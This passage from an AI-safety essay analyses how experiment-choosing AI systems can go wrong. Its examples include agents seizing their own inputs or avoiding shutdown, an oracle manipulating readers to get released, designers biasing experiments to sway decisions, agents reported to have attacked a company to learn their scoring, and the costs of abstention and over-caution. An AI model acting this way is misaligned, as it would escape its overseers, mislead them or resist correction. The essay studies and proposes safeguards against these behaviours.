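A greedy designer would leave the cabinet closed, because opening it has no immediate gain. The gain from access also can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about A and B, which is only 0.095 bits after two readings that agree. But if access carries no penalty, even a tiny gain is better than none. Engineers can add a penalty. If it were 0.3 bits for opening the cabinet, the designer would do better to run the strong assay twice. But engineers would have to anticipate each kind of access and set a large enough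 penalty. Agents may also want information about their own assessment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents which attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to learn how they were being scored.

Expected information gain can also fail when an experiment changes the answer to the question. Suppose θ is whether a cell culture will be alive on Friday, and the program gives it even odds. If the program scores an experiment by subtracting its later uncertainty from today's 1 bit, killing the culture today scores the full bit because it settles the question. The predictive formula gives 0, because a program that plans to kill the culture can already predict what Friday's inspection will find. The two formulas agreed for the assays only because no assay could change which theory was true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose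 Catastrophic Risks* describes the same problem on a larger scale, where an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions may try to make the world more predictable.

### Agents that only want to learn

The question of A or B contains only one bit, but some theorists have studied agents that try to learn everything about their world. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) places such an agent halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a similar method of prediction to maximize reward. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

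The agent considers every computable program that could be producing its observations and gives each a prior probability. Let ρ(h) be the total prior probability of the programs still consistent with its history h. The agent's utility is −ρ(h) at a fixed number of steps in the future, so it tries to rule out programs with as much total prior probability as it can by then. With four equally likely programs, an observation that differs in all four lowers ρ from 1 to 0.25, while one that is the same in all four leaves ρ at 1.

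The same year, Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* how different agents would behave if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations. They then made the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their code.

| Agent | What it maximizes | With a delusion box | With a delusion box and mortality |
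|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward contained in its observations | Gives itself the maximum reward | Acts like an agent that only tries to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the goal achieved | Resembles a survival agent, but has to give up some information |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Resembles a survival agent, but has to give up some information |
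| Knowledge-seeking | Programs ruled out | Does not use the box consistently | Behaves as intended, but more cautiously |

An agent that could earn an average reward of 0.5 without the box would start using the box once it was more than two-thirds sure the box existed. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it already knows what it told the box to show. Unlike real observations, those observations can't help it decide between programs that contain a box.

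Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent and the box assumes the agent already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with the survival agent in a special case where the agent's only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing.

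*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* takes a different approach by defining an agent's utility on its model of the environment instead of on its inputs. Expected information gain has a similar advantage, since the designer calculates it from a model that can include the jammed reader. Both approaches need an accurate model. According to the paper, an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

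Orseau himself made the main criticism of the 2011 agent. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he explained that it works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, which he thought could well be called self-delusion. Like maximum entropy sampling, the agent seeks whatever it can't predict. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes how a rich enough noise generator can trap such agents and stop them from exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that they can fail even without noise, in environments whose probabilities add up to less than one.

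Information gain avoids the noise problem, just as it gave the broken assay a value of zero. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that maximizes information gain. It shows that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it never takes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contrasts the two kinds of agent in the same terms, though they behave alike when there is no noise.

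These results show that the agent behaves as defined, but not that it is safe for anyone else. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Permanent shutdown would be such a trap, because the agent could no longer learn. The same avoidance probably explains why the threat of death makes Ring and Orseau's agent, in their words, "somewhat more timorous". Although the agent has no reason to deceive itself, it still has an incentive to keep running and to explore as much as it can.

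### Aiming at another person's beliefs

The designer's calculation works equally well on someone else's beliefs. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

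With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation leads to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. The probability of an incriminating report is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the probability of guilt after such a report is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of the time, although only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. This is the most that any investigation could achieve, by the p/c limit.

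In the report's notation, θ is guilt, d is the investigation and y is its result. A designer that used expected information gain would choose the perfect investigation, which gains 0.881 bits. The prosecutor's investigation gains only 0.281 bits, and it doesn't help the judge, whose decisions after it are correct 70 percent of the time, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone.

An assay designer with a stake in the laboratory's decision could do the same. The project described earlier is worth starting when the probability of A is above two-thirds. If A and B are equally likely, the strong assay leads the laboratory to start the project half the time, with an expected value of 0.35. A designer rewarded whenever the project starts would prefer an assay that is always positive if A is true and positive slightly less than half the time if B is true. The laboratory would then start the project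 almost 75 percent of the time, and the assay would be worth almost nothing to the laboratory.

The designer needs the laboratory's prior and threshold to do this, but it needs no model of itself and tells no lies. Planner, the program that chose assays to inform Learner, already modeled another program's beliefs and would need only a different score to become a persuader. This strongly supports the claim that the score matters more than the epistemic self-model. It also means that checking a system's reports for accuracy is not enough if the system chooses the experiments and has a stake in the decision.

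### Removing the stake from an oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) changes how an oracle is scored while assuming that the oracle is as dangerous as possible. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, prefers escape to everything else, and knows an answer that would make its users release it. If its reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, it gives the answer that gets it released.

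Their "counterfactual oracle" receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic checker waits for the real outcome and scores the answer's accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. Manipulating readers therefore brings the oracle no reward, and distorting an answer to do so lowers its score whenever the answer is hidden. The oracle does best by answering as if nobody will read its answer, even though it knows how to escape.

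Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was hidden, a company's profit was a fixed number. When it was public, investors reacted, and the profit was 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if the fixed number was 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. The experiment shows how much accuracy the method loses, but it doesn't test safety, because such a small network can't manipulate anyone.

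The safety argument depends on a checker that the oracle can't manipulate. The method also restricts what people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. And they can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

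### How Scientist AI would choose experiments

The Scientist AI design tries to avoid a stake in another way. It would learn to propose experiments entirely from simulated results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a generator, a neural network that proposes experiments, and an estimator, a second network that predicts their information gain. The estimator trains on simulated examples:

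1. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment, for example the strong assay.
2. The system draws a relevant theory from its current probabilities, for example theory A.
3. It simulates a result as if that theory were true, for example a positive reading.
4. It divides the probability of the result under that theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm. Here that is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits.
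5. The estimator learns to predict this number from the description of the experiment alone.

A negative reading under A would give log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, which is the expected gain of the strong assay and the value the estimator learns to predict.

The generator then trains on the estimator's predictions using GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to propose high-scoring options more often without always picking the best one. If the generator proposed each assay in proportion to its gain, it would propose the strong assay about 95 percent of the time and the weak one about 5 percent. People run the chosen experiments, and a guardrail blocks dangerous or unethical ones.

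During this training, the generator is rewarded for expected gain under the system's present theories, not for real results, so falsifying a stored belief would bring no reward. However, the estimator will make mistakes, and a generator that seeks high scores will tend to find experiments that the estimator overrates.

The paper still warns of tampering with the data source, so it treats the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world. It would also exclude tampering from the scope of the experiment. Because its computations are outside that world, the AI can't propose to overwrite its own beliefs or take over more processors for its calculations. But a reader on a laboratory bench isn't one of the AI's computations, so someone has to specify which changes to it count as tampering. That can be difficult because cleaning and recalibrating a reader also change its readings.

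Gaining access is harder to rule out. A proposal for a larger telescope or a restricted virus sample may be good science, and a high expected gain is an honest reason to make it. Whether to approve it then depends on the guardrail and the people who run the experiments. A long series of experiments is a kind of action plan, and the paper acknowledges that asking the AI for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking even without a formal reward.

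### Training that ignores consequences

The 2026 version of Scientist AI focuses on how training selects a predictor. Bengio and colleagues start with a prior and a fixed set of observations, which together determine a posterior. The training objective reaches its minimum only when the predictor's answers match that posterior. To make training consequence-invariant, engineers must not reward, penalize or select a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rule also applies when they choose which saved version of the network to keep.

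The predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers. In the example of the company that would make 6 without a forecast, a published forecast of 10.5 would be correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Separate code, the "Scaffold", searches for forecasts that remain correct once people have read them. If it finds several, it must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

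Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should not change how training treats a predictor. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the number will rise, that becomes the true probability. A predictor with a goal could guide the number to 10 by forecasting that a rise is likely whenever the number is below 10 and that a fall is likely whenever it is above 10, and all its forecasts would be well calibrated. A symmetrical predictor can't do this, because it would have to push the number equally hard toward −10.

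It could, however, pull the number toward 0, which stays the same when its sign is flipped. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also say the formal symmetry is hard to test from a system's behavior, and they leave for future work exactly how it relates to the plain rule about rewards.

They then prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind a guardrail. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with about the same training error. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. The chance is then at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

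The proof is simple once R and C are given, but nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each mistake had an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes may be far from independent, because a network that has learned something false about what harms vulnerable people could make the same mistake in thousands of conversations.

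### When the system helps to choose its next data

Each training run uses fixed data, but scientific work needs many runs. The system proposes experiments that address its current uncertainty, people carry them out, and the results go into a larger dataset for the next training run. Each predictor therefore influences what the next one learns. This feedback loop is dangerous in the way Bengio and colleagues fear only if something in it selects predictors for their effects.

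Bengio and colleagues give a partial answer. Suppose the first predictor had a hidden preference for theory A and skewed its answers to influence future data. Its training would have ended before those data arrived, so they could not reinforce the preference. They would enter the next run as ordinary evidence to explain. But the paper's causal models only prevent a predictor from influencing its own training data, not the data for later runs. The safety theorem covers a single predictor and is not extended to a chain of runs.

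Engineers could introduce selection between runs without noticing. If a laboratory trains ten systems and keeps the one whose experiments led to the most discoveries, it is selecting systems by their consequences. The rule against choosing saved versions by their effects would forbid this within a run. A laboratory that revises its network's architecture after every disappointing year does something similar more slowly, and inspecting any one training run wouldn't reveal this selection.

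The risk also depends on whether each run starts with a new random network, in which case the fraction R is the same each time, or continues from the last run's network, in which case the increases can multiply. With a factor of up to 1,000 per run, three runs could raise the fraction of dangerous predictors from one in a trillion to as much as one in a thousand.

A loop can also preserve mistakes without any hidden goal. Suppose the system wrongly gives one theory a probability of 0.999. The strong assay would have an expected gain of only 0.0025 bits, about 200 times less than for a question at even odds. The system would keep testing other questions, and the next dataset would contain nothing to correct the mistake. If the mistake came from poor training, retraining might fix it. If it came from the prior or a wrong likelihood, it would probably persist. Bengio and colleagues assume that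 the data become fully informative in the long run, but a system that chooses its own experiments might not meet that condition.

They also require that nobody has selected the data to make the posterior itself cause a particular effect. They think this would be difficult and unlikely to happen by accident, and they don't analyze such attacks. Choosing experiments by expected gain isn't such an attack. But if a person or another AI system with a stake in the answer chose among the proposed experiments, they could act like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, and the predictor would honestly report the result.

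The paper's discussion of tools comes closest to covering an experiment generator. Any learned component that selects tool calls should count as successful when it improves the predictor's fit to the posterior, not when it achieves an effect in the world. Training the predictor itself on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove.

A generator trained on simulated gains is consistent with this advice. Rewarding the generator for the measured drop in the next predictor's uncertainty after each round would bring back the stored-entropy score, even if engineers did it to correct the estimator's mistakes. If a jammed reader made the next predictor falsely confident, the generator would earn a reward for proposing the experiment.

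Real results can correct the generator without rewarding it. Suppose they show that the strong assay errs one time in five instead of one time in ten. Engineers can put the new error rate into the model, which lowers the assay's expected gain at even odds from 0.531 to 0.278 bits, and then retrain the generator on the corrected simulations.

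## Narrower exclusions and what they cost

A laboratory can't be certain that training has removed every stake a system has in the results, so it might also restrict what the system represents about itself. The bluntest rule would forbid the system to represent its own uncertainty. A system under this rule couldn't abstain when it probably lacks the answer, pass a hard question to a person, apply a stricter limit when its estimate is uncertain, or choose the test it would learn most from.

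### A harm check that depends on uncertainty

Scientist AI's guardrail would lose its basis, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes it as estimating the probability of harm by averaging over all plausible theories. Suppose a reaction releases toxic gas with probability 0.08 if theory B is true and never does if theory A is true. If the theories are equally likely, the probability of harm is 0.04, so a guardrail with a 1 percent limit blocks the reaction. A system that had to settle on one theory might choose A and approve the reaction. The paper warns that ordinary training allows this, because it doesn't penalize a network for assigning all probability to one of two theories that fit the data equally well.

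The experimenter can use the same uncertainty to work out what would make the reaction acceptable. A positive reading from the strong assay would lower the probability of B to 0.1 and the probability of harm to 0.008, which is under the limit.

Bengio and colleagues add a rule for withholding answers. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without its answer, and the system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability too much. If the probability is 0.001 without the answer and 0.003 with it, releasing the answer would triple the probability, so a system that allows at most a doubling would withhold it. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which may be false when a doctor needs one in an emergency.

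### How well language models abstain

Language models often answer when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made abstention 24 percent worse on average, even in mathematics and science. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical questions that lacked necessary clinical information. GPT-4o abstained most often, but only in 38.2 percent of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure may not hold for current models.

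Models guess partly because of how they are usually trained. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit for a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know". With a credit of 0.8, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of success.

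Standard reinforcement learning often failed with this reward. Some models learned to abstain every time and then had almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximized a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of avoiding an error. The log probability of success falls steeply as success becomes rare, so a model that always abstains still gets a strong push to try.

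A model with 4 billion parameters was trained to follow instructions about how cautious to be. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, its error rate fell from 79.1 percent under the boldest instruction to 8.9 percent under the most cautious one, while its rate of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Because this model got most problems wrong under the boldest instruction, it had unusually many errors to avoid, and a stronger model would gain less from caution.

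The caution carried over to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, the model's score for abstaining at the right times rose from 0.472 under a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 under the most cautious one. A standard instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590. In the game Minesweeper, giving credit for stopping safely even increased success, from 67.4 to 77.4 percent, and cut errors from 17.0 to 6.0 percent.

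### Whether a probability is enough

These uses may require only a probability, not a model of how it will change. To abstain, a system needs the probability that its answer is right. To defer, it can compare that probability with a specialist's success rate. The guardrail needs the 0.04. The predictive formula selects informative tests without computing any later belief.

Even the decision to test before acting doesn't require later beliefs. Take the project worth +1 if A is true and −2 if B is. At even odds, the strong assay comes out positive with A true in 45 percent of cases and with B true in 5 percent. Starting the project after a positive reading therefore contributes

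0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.35,

and starting it after a negative one would contribute 0.05 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.85, so the laboratory should then do nothing. The free assay is worth 0.35, the same value as the posteriors gave. The calculation does assume that whoever decides will pick the better action after each reading.

The stricter limit for unreliable estimates is harder to fit into this argument, because it depends on how far the system's own output may be from the correct probability. But a separate program can compute that margin of error and adjust the limit, so the system doesn't have to represent it.

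The experiments of Arora and colleagues mostly support the argument. Their method trains on outcomes alone, without labels for problems that are too hard and without a separate model of uncertainty. It also worked on a small network that moves through a maze, can retreat to a safe square, and has no language in which to describe itself. Before abstaining, however, the language models often wrote that they weren't confident. Since the fallback was a first-person sentence, the task encouraged some self-description.

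In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence guiding a model's behavior is more complicated than a single probability. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The probability a model had assigned to its first answer predicted whether it would abstain. So did a separate confidence rating that the model gave after being shown that answer, although the rating was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Adding an activity pattern associated with high confidence to one model made it abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more.

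These results count against the simplest form of the argument, which relies only on the answer's probability. But both measures concern present confidence, and the task didn't require a model to predict how new evidence would change that confidence. A ban on representing uncertainty would therefore remove useful safeguards, most of which would remain under a ban on epistemic self-models. Narrower restrictions can target other kinds of self-content.

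### Batch designs only

A batch designer chooses all its experiments in advance, so it never forecasts what it will choose after a particular result. It may still represent its beliefs and how the whole batch would change them.

This restriction loses no information in the example of the two bits and half the information in the example of the two notebooks. It can also require more experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to decide between A and B with an error rate of at most about 1.2 percent. If it repeats the strong assay until one kind of reading is two ahead, it needs 2.4 runs on average. A batch needs five runs to be that reliable, and the laboratory has to do all five even if the first few agree.

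The restriction weakens if people use the designer repeatedly, because the series as a whole is adaptive when each week's posterior becomes the next week's prior. A batch can also contain a plan, such as the fixed sequence "open the locked cabinet, then run the perfect assay". This sequence yields 1 bit, which is more than two runs of the strong assay would.

Engineers could keep the cabinet closed by forbidding the designer to look ahead, which would make it greedy. But a greedy designer also assigns no value to either of the two bits, and it gains 0.057 bits where a batch gains 1. The restriction removes both plans because the designer cannot distinguish preparing for a measurement from preparing for unauthorized access.

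### One program to design and another to learn

Neither Planner nor Learner needs to represent its own beliefs. The main drawback is having to keep Planner's copy of Learner's beliefs up to date. For example, the two assays are equally informative at even odds, but one is more informative once A has a probability of 0.9. If Learner has reached 0.9 but Planner's copy still contains 0.5, Planner will rate the assays equally and may choose the one that gains 0.093 bits over the one that gains 0.186.

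Scientist AI's separate experiment generator has a similar problem. It reflects the probabilities when it was trained, so new results make its proposals outdated until engineers retrain it.

The division may also fail as a safety measure, because it moves the self-content without reducing it. Planner still models another program's beliefs, as a persuader would. A single designer that uses the predictive formula contains less of this knowledge than Planner does.

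### People choose and run the experiments

If only people run the experiments, as in the Scientist AI design, the program doesn't need the command log that would let Controller locate itself. The laboratory works more slowly but still has the program's ranking, and people can refuse a proposal to open the cabinet.

If people also choose the experiments, the program doesn't need the variable d and can report only the probabilities of A and B. How much information is lost then depends on how well people choose. Someone who picked between the strong and the weak assay at random would gain 0.280 bits on average instead of 0.531. The loss could be much greater in real research, where there are too many possible experiments for anyone to list.

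Either arrangement could become a formality. If the manager always runs the top recommendation, printing "strong" has the same effect as ordering the strong assay, and a program with an entry for its own output could use that entry to plan. The people choosing may also have a stake in the answer, like the prosecutor who designs the investigation. Human choice is still a safeguard against visibly dangerous proposals, but a weak one against a biased assay that looks like good science.

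### Leaving the AI out of the hypothetical world

If the AI's computations are treated as outside the hypothetical world, the AI can't forecast the effects of its answers or plan changes to its own memory. It also loses the rule for withholding answers, because it can't compare the harm from releasing an answer with the harm from withholding it if its answers have no effects in that world. The 2025 design has a second copy of the AI judge whether releasing the first copy's answer could cause harm. The second copy can treat the first as an ordinary part of the world.

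The other drawback is that the exclusion can cover instruments. The reader for the strong assay might be a program that interprets photographs and runs on the same computer as the designer. If engineers count that program among the AI's computations, the designer has no variable for whether the reader is faulty. It will then overrate the assay, at 0.531 bits instead of 0.320, and it can't assign any value to the calibration test.

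The method can also fail when the training data rule out the hypothetical. The probability of an answer given a hypothetical is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the hypothetical, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. For example, the data might record that a laboratory ran an assay because the AI recommended it, while the question stipulates that the AI never had contact with that laboratory. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and the paper warns that a hidden agent could use this freedom to influence events. The paper proposes that the guardrail reject contradictory or extremely improbable questions, so engineers have to write hypotheticals that remove the AI without contradicting what it has learned.

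### Separating "world" and "self" variables

Byrnes suggested labeling some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then checking that the two never mix. Type-checking in programming languages is similar, and can stop a programmer from adding a date to a price.

The labels are hard to assign for the two-assay designer. Its θ and y clearly belong to the world, but the 0.5 is the designer's degree of belief about the world. If the 0.5 counts as "self", every use of Bayes' rule violates the separation, because the rule multiplies that number by a likelihood. A more workable scheme labels the 0.5 as "world" and reserves "self" for statements about that number, such as "this program gives A a probability of 0.5".

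Byrnes's attention mechanism could then still use the world model's uncertainties to select a test, but the result enters the world model. If data about anthropology arrive because the system was unsure about anthropology, their arrival carries information about the system. A strict check would forbid this, which would rule out choosing any experiment by uncertainty. To allow such choices, engineers would have to exempt the name of the chosen test from the check. With 1,000 tests to choose from, each name can carry up to about 10 bits, so 100 rounds could carry up to about 1,000 bits about the system into its world model.

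The separation also has the reader problem if "self" includes built-in instruments. A separate module could calibrate them on a fixed schedule, but the designer couldn't decide when calibrating them would be more useful than running another assay.

Neural networks are a bigger obstacle. Unlike code, a network has no labels on its concepts for a checker to verify, and one pattern of activity may carry both kinds of information. The method therefore suits small, handwritten designers, where it is least needed.

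### A fixed menu of permitted experiments

A menu prevents the designer from proposing actions such as jamming the reader, overwriting the register or opening the cabinet. It leaves the epistemic self-model intact, since the designer can still work out how each listed experiment would change its beliefs. This restriction on actions is useful because the unsafe plans described earlier all depended on an unusual action.

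Its drawback is that the menu can leave out useful experiments. A laboratory that forgot to include the calibration test would lose 0.105 bits of information when it had material for only one assay on a doubtful reader. Reviewers who admitted experiments only for their individual information gain would reject measuring either of the two bits, though measuring both settles the question. Nobody can list every useful experiment in an open field of research, so the menu would favor tests that people already know.

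Limiting the designer to a menu of experiments can still allow harm through combinations. A menu of 1,000 experiments contains 499,500 pairs, too many for reviewers to check each one. The menu also doesn't remove any stake the designer has in the laboratory's decision. A designer rewarded for starting the project may find a suitably biased assay on the list.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering could remove reports about AI projects, descriptions of the machine and accounts of how laboratories use it. That would make it harder for a system to work out which machine it is, but it would not remove an epistemic self-model that comes from the algorithm. A program that plans by computing its later beliefs will compute them for chemistry, astronomy or any other subject, and the two-assay designer has no text to filter.

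A remark by Bengio and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for systems that learn from text. The statement "given these data, the probability of A is above 0.8" follows mathematically from the prior and the data, so it is true or false even if nobody ever wrote it down. Starting from even odds, one positive reading from the strong assay gives a probability of 0.9, so the statement is true. A system that understands the question and can do the arithmetic can answer it. To prevent this, engineers would have to remove the reading, the prior or the mathematics, and a scientific system needs all three.

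The statement describes the ideal posterior, though. It leaves out that the network's own output may differ from that posterior, and it doesn't identify the posterior as the system's own. Filtering may still keep out both facts, if the network can't learn them from its records or its training. But training may get around the filter. The language models that learned to abstain practiced on mathematics problems that contained nothing about the models themselves. Their result shows that rewards can teach a system to respond to its own limits without any text describing them, although it isn't a test of filtered data, because earlier training on general text had already supplied words such as "I don't know".

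### The restrictions compared

| Restriction | Self-content it removes | Main cost | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No represented uncertainty | The system's degrees of confidence | Abstention, deferral, the harm check and informative tests | Leaves overconfident answers |
| Batch designs only | Forecasts of its later choices | 0.5 bits in the notebook example; more runs | Repeated batches; plans within a batch |
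| Separate planner and learner | Each program's model of its own beliefs | Out-of-date copies | The planner models another's beliefs |
| People choose and run experiments | Command log; choice of design | Speed; possibly worse choices | Routine approval; people with a stake |
| AI outside the hypothetical world | Effects of its outputs; its own memory | Harm check on its answers; calibration of built-in readers | Contradictory hypotheticals |
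| Separate variable types | Links between world model and self-information | Calibration of built-in readers | Test choices leak information; networks lack labels |
| Fixed menu | None; removes unlisted actions | Useful experiments left off the list | Harmful combinations; biased choices |
| Filtered training data | Descriptions of the machine and its use | Lost knowledge of AI and computing | The algorithm still produces the self-model |
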